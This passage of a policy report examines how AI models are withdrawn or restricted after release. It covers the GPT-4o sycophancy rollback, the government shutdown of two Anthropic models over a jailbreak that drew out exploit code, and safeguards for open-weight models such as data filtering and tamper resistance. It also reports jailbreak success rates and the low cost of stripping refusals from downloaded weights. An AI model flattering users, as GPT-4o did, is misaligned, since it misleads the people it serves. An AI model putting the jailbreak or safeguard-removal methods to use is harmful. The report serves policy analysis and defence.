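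Theft is also a smaller danger for a fleet of cars than for a hosted model. Someone who stole a Waymo would have only one car, the company would notice it was gone, and the thief could not copy it the way one can copy a model's weights.

Most passengers, like the operator, want the car to arrive safely. They don't try to make it pass a school bus, so a good correction should keep working. Attackers who use an AI model, however, look for a new way around each safeguard. Waymo's experience is therefore more useful for judging accidental harms, such as an AI agent damaging a system its user told it to maintain, than deliberate misuse. Even for accidents, a developer that hosts a model would need to match Waymo's ability to find faults and trace their causes before it could repair them.

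Outsiders can also see failures more easily on a road than in the use of an AI model. Austin's school buses carried cameras that photographed cars passing the stop arm, so the district could count violations without asking Waymo. The victim of a cyberattack seldom knows whether the attacker used a model, or which one. A public body checking whether a developer's correction had worked would have to rely much more on the developer's logs, and the Cruise case shows why it would need the legal power to demand them in full.

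## Withdrawing or repairing an AI model after release

A developer that hosts its model can change it for every user at once, much as Waymo updates its cars. The developer can respond to a fault in four ways.

| Action | Example | What users had afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change the safeguards | Anthropic added a filter to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | The same model, with more blocked requests |
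| Restore an earlier version | OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 | The model as it was before the update |
| Block some users | Anthropic restored Claude Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations in June 2026 | The full model for those organisations, nothing for the rest |
| Switch the model off | Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 | Anthropic's other models |

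Changing a safeguard disturbs users least, but the developer must understand the fault well enough to correct it. Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version lacked the fault, and blocking some users requires knowing who they are. A developer can switch a model off without knowing any of this.

### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

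| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began to restore the earlier version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Restored it for free users first, then for paying users |

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. Changing it requires no new training, so OpenAI could reduce the flattery within hours. Restoring the earlier version took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Free and paying users got it back at different times (The Decoder, 2025).

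OpenAI had missed the problem before release because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and trusted the favourable results. It now thinks several changes combined to cause the fault, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, since many people enjoy it. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems of this kind block a launch.

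### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 9 June 2026. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the directive covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees.

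The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. A service that had already verified nationality could have blocked fewer people, but it would have had to collect that information from all its users.

Officials cited national security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, quotes a concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" from the justification for the directive. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, officials feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards with a jailbreak. The letter gave Anthropic no details.

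Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the concern arose from research at Amazon. Researchers there had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. On that evidence, the bypass gave attackers almost no advantage over the alternatives, so Δp was close to zero.

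Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security specialist who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. Birchall (2026) suggests in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* that the order may have had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic than with foreign users. The quarrel makes that motive plausible but does not prove it.

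The legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls normally cover things that leave the country, but as Tech Policy Press points out, a hosted model's weights stay on American servers when people abroad use it. US rules can also treat releasing a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting someone use Fable releases the technology behind it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers.

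### How the two models returned

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, was still unavailable. Anyone could open an account to use Fable, whereas the approved Mythos users were known organisations. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers the same day, at the administration's request.

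The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer because Anthropic had to restore access on each platform.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time; the user is then notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only a technique Anthropic already knew about, so it does not show how well the classifier would block a new one.

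Fable's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A minor jailbreak gets an answer only to a request of this kind, and Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor. Anthropic also said that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards considered both extraordinarily strong, which suggests that the repair made little difference to the overall risk.

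Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Their draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

A common scale could help developers and governments choose a proportionate response. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, and a new filter would have been enough. A widely known method that let beginners attack power grids would justify switching the model off while the developer looked for a repair.

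### What customers did in the meantime

Anthropic's other models stayed online, so many customers could switch to one of them. The software company Cosmic says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved all its customers' Fable tasks to Opus 4.8, with no downtime and without anyone having to change settings. But the fallback model was from the same provider, so the switch would have failed if the government had closed all of Anthropic's services.

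Other users were less prepared. British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). His statement does not establish what the hospitals were using it for or whether the loss affected any patients.

Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that businesses had no ready alternative to American AI, and advised them to gradually reduce their most critical dependencies. A hospital could start by testing a second model on its own tasks and keeping a manual procedure for anything urgent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of employees who use AI, because a future order might again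 apply only to foreigners.

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported that a competitor, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 as a download the day after the shutdown and advertised it as available across borders. Customers who moved to it gave up some of the protection of a hosted model's safeguards, but no foreign government could switch off their copies. A shutdown that drives many users to downloadable models could make later restrictions less effective.

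### Who else can use the switch

A government or company that can withdraw a model for safety reasons can also withdraw it for other reasons. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing who could use new models with "No law. No process. No oversight." The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the shutdown as a step towards normalising such cut-offs of foreign services.

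Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Such a process could require officials to show the developer their evidence, choose the least disruptive action that is adequate, and review the order after a fixed period. It would also need an emergency procedure, because waiting months for a hearing would prevent a rapid withdrawal. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the US framework for reviewing new models was still unpublished by October.

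Companies also change access for commercial reasons. A week after Fable's return, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it separately. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported that, after complaints, the company extended subscribers' access by a few days. Customers had notice this time and could still pay to use the model, so the disruption was much smaller than in June.

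A developer can also reduce a model's capabilities without telling anyone. When Anthropic launched Fable, it secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy a day later after researchers accused the company of sabotage (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Secrecy can make a safeguard harder for attackers to get around, but an honest user may then trust a poor answer or waste days looking for a mistake in their own work. With its later classifier, Anthropic avoids this problem by telling users when it has blocked a request.

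If a developer fails financially, its hosted models may disappear because nobody is paying to run them. Customers with their own copies could keep using them but would have to repair any faults themselves. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes the related argument that open weights protect customers from being locked into one provider. Developers could offer some of the same protection by arranging for another company to take over hosting if they failed, but the weights would then have to be secured against theft in two places.

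A sudden withdrawal can cause more harm than it prevents. In the earlier example, open sale of the model added $2 million of harm a month, or about $1.3 million over 19 days. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers. If they lost an average of $10 each in a 19-day shutdown, the total would be more than $3 million. For a model that could help cause a catastrophe, withdrawal could easily prevent more harm than it causes. A developer can reduce customers' losses by blocking only the dangerous requests, as Fable's filters do, or by keeping an older model available.

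### Noticing a fault and acting on it

Being able to withdraw a model quickly is of little use until the developer knows something is wrong. Suppose a fault does steady harm, the developer takes 30 days to notice it, and withdrawal takes one more day. Halving the withdrawal time would prevent less than 2% of the harm, while halving the time to notice would prevent 48%.

OpenAI recognised the flattery about two days after completing the GPT-4o release and had restored the earlier version about two days later. That is fast, but hundreds of millions of people were using the product and the change was obvious in ordinary conversation. A fault that appears only when someone asks for a rare kind of help could go unnoticed for much longer.

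In the June case, by contrast, Amazon's researchers found the bypass and the government learned of it within three days of the launch. Switching the models off took hours, but building a repair and agreeing on their return took more than two weeks. Waymo likewise needed longer to understand and correct its school-bus fault than to update the cars.

Developers can notice more problems if they keep records and make reporting easy for outsiders. Anthropic requires customers to let it store their Fable data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this reduces customers' goodwill. It has also opened a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night.

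### Measures against published weights

In the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam thinks export controls can still work after that, but only at the right chokepoints, which are places that many users have to go through and that a government can regulate. For AI, the most likely candidates are large download sites, cloud companies and suppliers of advanced chips.

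| Measure | Whom it can affect | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing weights from download sites | People looking for an easy copy | Anyone who has a copy or finds another source |
| Rules for cloud companies | Customers who rent machines or use a hosted version | Anyone with suitable chips or a willing host abroad |
| Rules for business users | Companies that regulators can inspect | Criminals and foreign states |
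| Licence terms | Companies that fear a lawsuit | Anonymous users |
| Export controls | Companies that do business with the country imposing them | Foreign publishers, domestic attackers and people who already have a copy |

Removing a model from Hugging Face would make it harder for beginners to find and would stop some software from downloading it automatically, but it would not delete copies held elsewhere. Tech Policy Press argues that governments must find some way to restrict dangerous open models, despite the objection that people can share weights around the world in minutes. It opposes a general ban, but wants developers of open models to have the same duty as other developers to reduce foreseeable risks. That duty would be most useful before publication, when the developer can still withhold the weights.

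Rules for hosting companies could do more, because many users lack the chips to run a large model themselves. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse, and that governments should abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims. Such rules would be harder to apply to companies that only rent out machines, because those companies would have to start inspecting what many customers expect to keep private.

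Some American officials want to go further against Chinese models. In September, Lawfare described talk of making companies liable for hosting them, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. Liability could lead a large American cloud company to drop a model within days. But it would also hurt customers who use the model harmlessly, and an attacker could still run the model on machines rented elsewhere.

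Licence terms are an even weaker means of control. A developer can put stricter terms on its next model, but may have no right to change those it has already granted. Even where a licence allows termination, the developer has to identify the user and go to court to enforce it. The risk of a lawsuit might persuade a bank to stop using the model, but it will not stop an extortion gang.

Export controls are hard to apply to models that anyone can download for free. An article on Just Security explains that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. US licensing rules have so far exempted open-weight models, partly because nobody can contain copies after publication. A government could instead forbid its developers to publish certain weights. A second article on Just Security warns that shutting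 down American open-weight development would push users towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), also published by Lawfare, in November, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it uses. Whether a ban can be enforced depends largely on what it forbids. A government can enforce a ban on publication against the few developers in its territory that can train such models, and a ban on hosting against known cloud companies. A ban on possessing the weights would be far harder to enforce. Any of these bans could also hurt countries that chose open weights so that no foreign supplier could cut them off.

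### Why private copies remain out of reach

The owner of a private copy can run it without an internet connection. The download site may have records of which accounts fetched the file, but not of whom they passed it to. Searching for exact copies would miss versions that owners had fine-tuned or compressed. To withdraw the model, officials would therefore have to search private machines, including many in countries that would not cooperate.

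Even a nearly complete recall could fail. If 10,000 people held copies and 99.9% of them deleted theirs, ten people would still have the weights, and any of them could post the weights again. The holders most likely to refuse also have the most reason to hide a copy.

Measures against published weights can still discourage amateurs, as restrictions on cold medicines closed small methamphetamine laboratories. But lawful businesses will usually comply and many attackers will not, so these measures mainly burden legitimate users. In the earlier example, a rule that stopped 20% of attackers would prevent $0.4 million of the $2 million in monthly harm, and would be worthwhile only if legitimate users lost less than that. Defenders can also reduce the harm by patching the flaws that a published model can find, which protects the patched systems from every copy, including untraceable ones.

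## Safeguards for models that users hold themselves

Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, but they can limit what the model is able to do before publication, or give the weights only to people they have approved. Refusals alone offer little protection, because people who hold the weights can remove the refusals cheaply. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

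Filters that run alongside a downloaded model help careful businesses but do not stop attackers, who can leave them out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes one such filter, a small classifier that the French company Mistral released in August 2026. It screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

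A model learns most of what it knows in the first and longest stage of training, from an enormous collection of text. If that text contains nothing about biological weapons, the model has no hidden knowledge of them for an attacker to recover, so the attacker has to teach it the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with risky biology, such as "pathogen". The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main collection. The milder filter also removed them all for most of the training, but in the last phase it kept those that a classifier labelled harmless. Filtering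 used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, which did not show the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

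Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either. This is the best result so far for any safeguard that stays in a downloaded model, but it has several limits:

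- The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a well-funded group could go much further.
- The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt.
- The models were far smaller than today's best, and the test measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out an attack.

A second method, circuit breaking, partly makes up for filtering's weakness to supplied text. It scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, so the model has difficulty using a passage even when one is supplied. On its own, circuit breaking wore off quickly when the model was fine-tuned on harmless data. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can look up the passage may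 not need the model. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model could help by explaining and connecting many passages.

The researchers also tried training models on false information about the subject. This was no better than filtering and often increased the models' scores, perhaps because they learned to recognise likely answers even from false biology.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that filtering training data works best for removing a whole field of science, and less well for niche topics or general attitudes such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another fails. A developer may also discover that a filter is bad only at the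 end of a long training run.

Filtering is less suitable for guarding against hacking, because removing what attackers need would also make the model less useful to defenders. Models can also learn to find vulnerabilities by practising, as GLM-5.3 did, and filtering text would not prevent that.

Filtering also makes a model less useful to biologists, since it removes many harmless documents. A developer that hosts a filtered model could let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material, which would be a form of vetted access. Tse and colleagues mention a related idea in which the developer trains selected abilities into separate modules and leaves those modules out of the published version. Researchers have shown this only in small models.

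### Training a model to resist alteration

An attacker can undo any safeguard in a model's weights with enough further training, so developers can only hope to make the work too slow or expensive for most people. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* described the methods available at the time as easy to undo in minutes. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks still defeat such defences.

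Some of these methods try to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which helps explain why leaving the material out of the training data works better. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a newer method that aims to stop a released model from learning a chosen ability while keeping it useful for everything else. If it worked against determined attackers, it would complement filtering, which keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model but doesn't prevent the model from learning it later.

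Researchers test defences against different attacks, which makes it hard to tell which defence is best. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test and compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. A common test also makes it harder for a developer to overrate its own defence by trying only the attacks that the defence was designed to stop.

Making safeguards much more expensive to remove might not keep an altered model out of circulation. If removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost $120,000 instead of $1,200, most individual criminals would give up. But a group that reposted the altered model could split the cost among 1,000 users, at $120 each.

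Safeguards that resist alteration have a more certain benefit for honest users. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records might make it less safe without noticing. A safeguard that survives ordinary fine-tuning would prevent this, even if a skilled attacker could still remove it.

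### Weights for approved institutions

Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open to everyone, but only credentialed researchers could download those that exceed a safety threshold and still have clear scientific value. Their examples of such controlled access are dbGaP, a US archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, which holds similar data on British volunteers. Both check who is applying and require users to protect the data.

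Data banks show that institutions can run such checks routinely. However, the risk from a leak of model weights goes beyond harm to the people described in the data, which is the risk with stolen health records, because anyone who obtains the weights can use the model.

The risk depends heavily on how many institutions hold the weights and for how long. The table uses the earlier assumption that each institution has a 1% chance per year of leaking them.

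| Institutions with the weights | Chance of a leak in 5 months | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 18% | 33% |
| 200 | 57% | 87% | 98% |

A programme with 20 careful institutions could plausibly keep its model from leaking until an equivalent open model appeared, but one with 200 probably could not, unless its members were much better at security than assumed in the example.

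A developer could hide a different mark in each institution's copy of a model, so that it could trace a leaked copy to the institution it came from. Tse and colleagues describe marks that can survive some changes to the weights, although a skilled person can defeat them. The marks are useful mainly as a deterrent, because tracing a leak does not undo it.

Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers experiment with a model without receiving the weights. The weights then can't leak from the researchers' computers, but somebody has to pay to run and monitor the sandbox. The sandbox also has to let researchers examine the model's internal workings, or they will still need a copy of the weights for some safety research.

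### Hardware that runs a model without revealing it

A developer could also encrypt the weights before delivering them. A chip in the customer's machine would hold the key, decrypt the weights in a protected part of its memory and release only the model's answers. The customer could then keep sensitive data on its own premises, but could not copy or alter the model. If the key expired every month, the developer could withdraw the model by not renewing the key.

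Tse and colleagues think on-chip encryption and key management are promising, but nobody has demonstrated them with a model as large as today's best, so it is unclear how long the protection would last. The machine's owner can attack the protection in private for as long as they like, and a single success would release the weights permanently.

Protected hardware would also do little about a customer who asks the model for harmful help. The developer could run a filter inside the protected memory, where the customer could not switch it off. But if the customer's requests stayed private, the developer would have to rely almost entirely on blocking individual requests to stop misuse.

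An expiring key would also defeat one purpose of holding a copy, because the developer or its government could still cut the customer off by blocking the key's renewal.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), citing Z.ai's documentation, reports that the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than the company expected. Selected security partners examined the model in controlled settings. Paying customers could use a hosted version before the weights came out, but eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that only vetted partners could use sensitive functions for exploiting vulnerabilities.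 Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not neutral. OpenAI had also postponed an open-weight model over safety concerns in 2025.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the trained refusals came with the download. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the published model.

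The licence adds little control over attackers. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. This requirement covers the largest cloud companies, but not smaller hosts or people running private copies.

A month after GLM-5.3 was published, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone can check their results for GLM-5.3 because the weights are public. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks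 that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it.

### What two weeks can achieve

A short delay gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Serious flaws reported under Project Glasswing took two weeks to patch on average, so maintainers might barely have had time to fix a flaw they learned of on the first day before the delay ended. They would usually have needed more time than was left to fix one they learned of in the second week. Users would still have had to install each patch.

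The extra time is also small compared with how long closed models stay ahead. In July, AISI put that lead at four to seven months for hacking, so two more weeks would lengthen it by 7% to 12%. In the earlier example, suppose that anyone may use the hosted version and the developer stops 60% of its misuse. Holding back the weights for two weeks then avoids about $0.55 million of harm, compared with $6 million for five months.

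During the two-week delay, Z.ai could strengthen the refusals it had added after the first stage of training, but it could not realistically train a new base model on filtered text. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had already published in June.

The time is better used to find out how dangerous the published model could become. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits and filtering training data two of the most important precautions for open-weight models. In such an audit, testers receive the weights, alter them as an attacker might and measure how harmful they can make the model. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to judge an open model by what a well-equipped group could get out of it, and would therefore set a lower danger threshold for publishing a model than for hosting it. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards changes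 larger models more, which makes these audits especially important for the largest ones.

An audit reduces harm only if the developer acts on a bad result. Z.ai announced the length of its delay in advance and published on schedule, which may mean that the tests went well or that they had little influence on the decision. Under the framework it later co-wrote, a developer should suspend publication if a model crosses a specified danger line. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers consider not publishing high-risk models, and Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe to release openly.

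There is little public evidence so far of harm from GLM-5.3. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October, more than a month after publication, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is only weak evidence against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, because attacks are hard to trace to a particular model.

A developer with similar concerns could offer only the hosted version for 90 days, which would give maintainers the full time they usually have before a flaw becomes public.

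## How long restriction lasts before open models catch up

Even if a developer guards its own model carefully, attackers gain much the same ability once someone else publishes a comparable one. Tests of hacking ability in 2026 put the delay before a comparable open-weight model appears at about four to seven months. This estimate depends on what the tests measure and how the ability spreads.

### Theft, imitation and independent development

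The fastest way to match a restricted model is to steal its weights, because the copy is as good as the original from the first day. The known breach involving Mythos Preview was less serious. The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic was investigating how a group of users had gained unauthorised access to the model through a supplier's systems. Anthropic did not say that anyone had taken the weights.

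A stolen model may never become an open one. A spy agency would probably keep its copy secret, since publishing it would help rivals and reveal the theft. One well-equipped attacker would then have the model while it stayed restricted for everyone else, and researchers who compare published models would not notice.

A rival can also train its own model to imitate another model's answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suspected Z.ai of building GLM-5.2 this way from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suspicion remains unproven.

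Imitation probably does not fully explain Z.ai's progress. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes ten tests that required a model to find and exploit vulnerabilities that the testers had discovered themselves and never published, so the model could not have memorised the answers. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.1, did better on these tests than Claude Opus 4.6, which would be unlikely if it had only copied Opus 4.6.

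Vetting users makes a model harder to imitate because an imitator needs a large number of the model's answers. Only Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai would have had little chance to copy it directly. Z.ai could have learned from weaker public models and then improved on them through its own training.

Independent development is the hardest route to block, because no single company controls it. Better security can prevent theft, and limits on requests can slow imitation, but neither stops a competent rival from training a good model of its own. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and both were far better at hacking than earlier models. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report on Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish formidable systems as open weights.

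### How AISI measured the gap

AISI estimated the lag by matching each open model to a closed model with the same score and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it published results for two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on two kinds of test.

The first kind consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A data analyst with little security knowledge could solve the easiest, while the eight hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

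The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when new.

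The open models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices.

| Test | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | V4-Pro, $0.28 |
| One full run on the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46; V4-Pro, $1.19 |

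A low price can partly make up for lower ability, because an attacker can afford more attempts. But on a real network, each failed attempt may set off an alarm. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so its tests overstate how well all models would do on real networks, especially models that need many attempts.

AISI previously found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shrunk since then, but the two ranges overlap, the earlier figures come from internal tests, and the newer ones are based on only two models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It gives less weight to the network results because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

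The lag between closed and open models is shortest on the day an open model comes out, so measuring it then understates the average. Suppose a new open model appears every two months and each matches a closed model four months older. If closed models gained an ability just too late for one open release to match it, open models would not have it until the next release, almost two months later. Lags would therefore range from four to six months and average five.

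AISI warned that its results do not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into an index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Some testers think an open model caught up with it in August 2026.

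### Where the tests agree and disagree

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached nearly the same conclusion as AISI about GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6, which is four months older, in hacking ability and GPT-5.2, which is six months older, in overall ability. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and switched off the closed models' external filters, so it was comparing the models' abilities rather than how often they refused requests.

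GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best closed models. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards full control when given 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The other consists of security puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | Security puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
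| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Yet SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos at finding one common kind of website flaw, which lets a user open other people's records. Both results can be right, because finding a flaw and building a working attack, or exploit, are different skills. Epoch AI concluded that models were already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. Mythos's clearest advantage was in writing exploits, where GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much.

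In July, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target, which the most capable models did on about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models.

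Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who could try seven times unnoticed would have about an even chance of succeeding. The institutes called their assessment preliminary and based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

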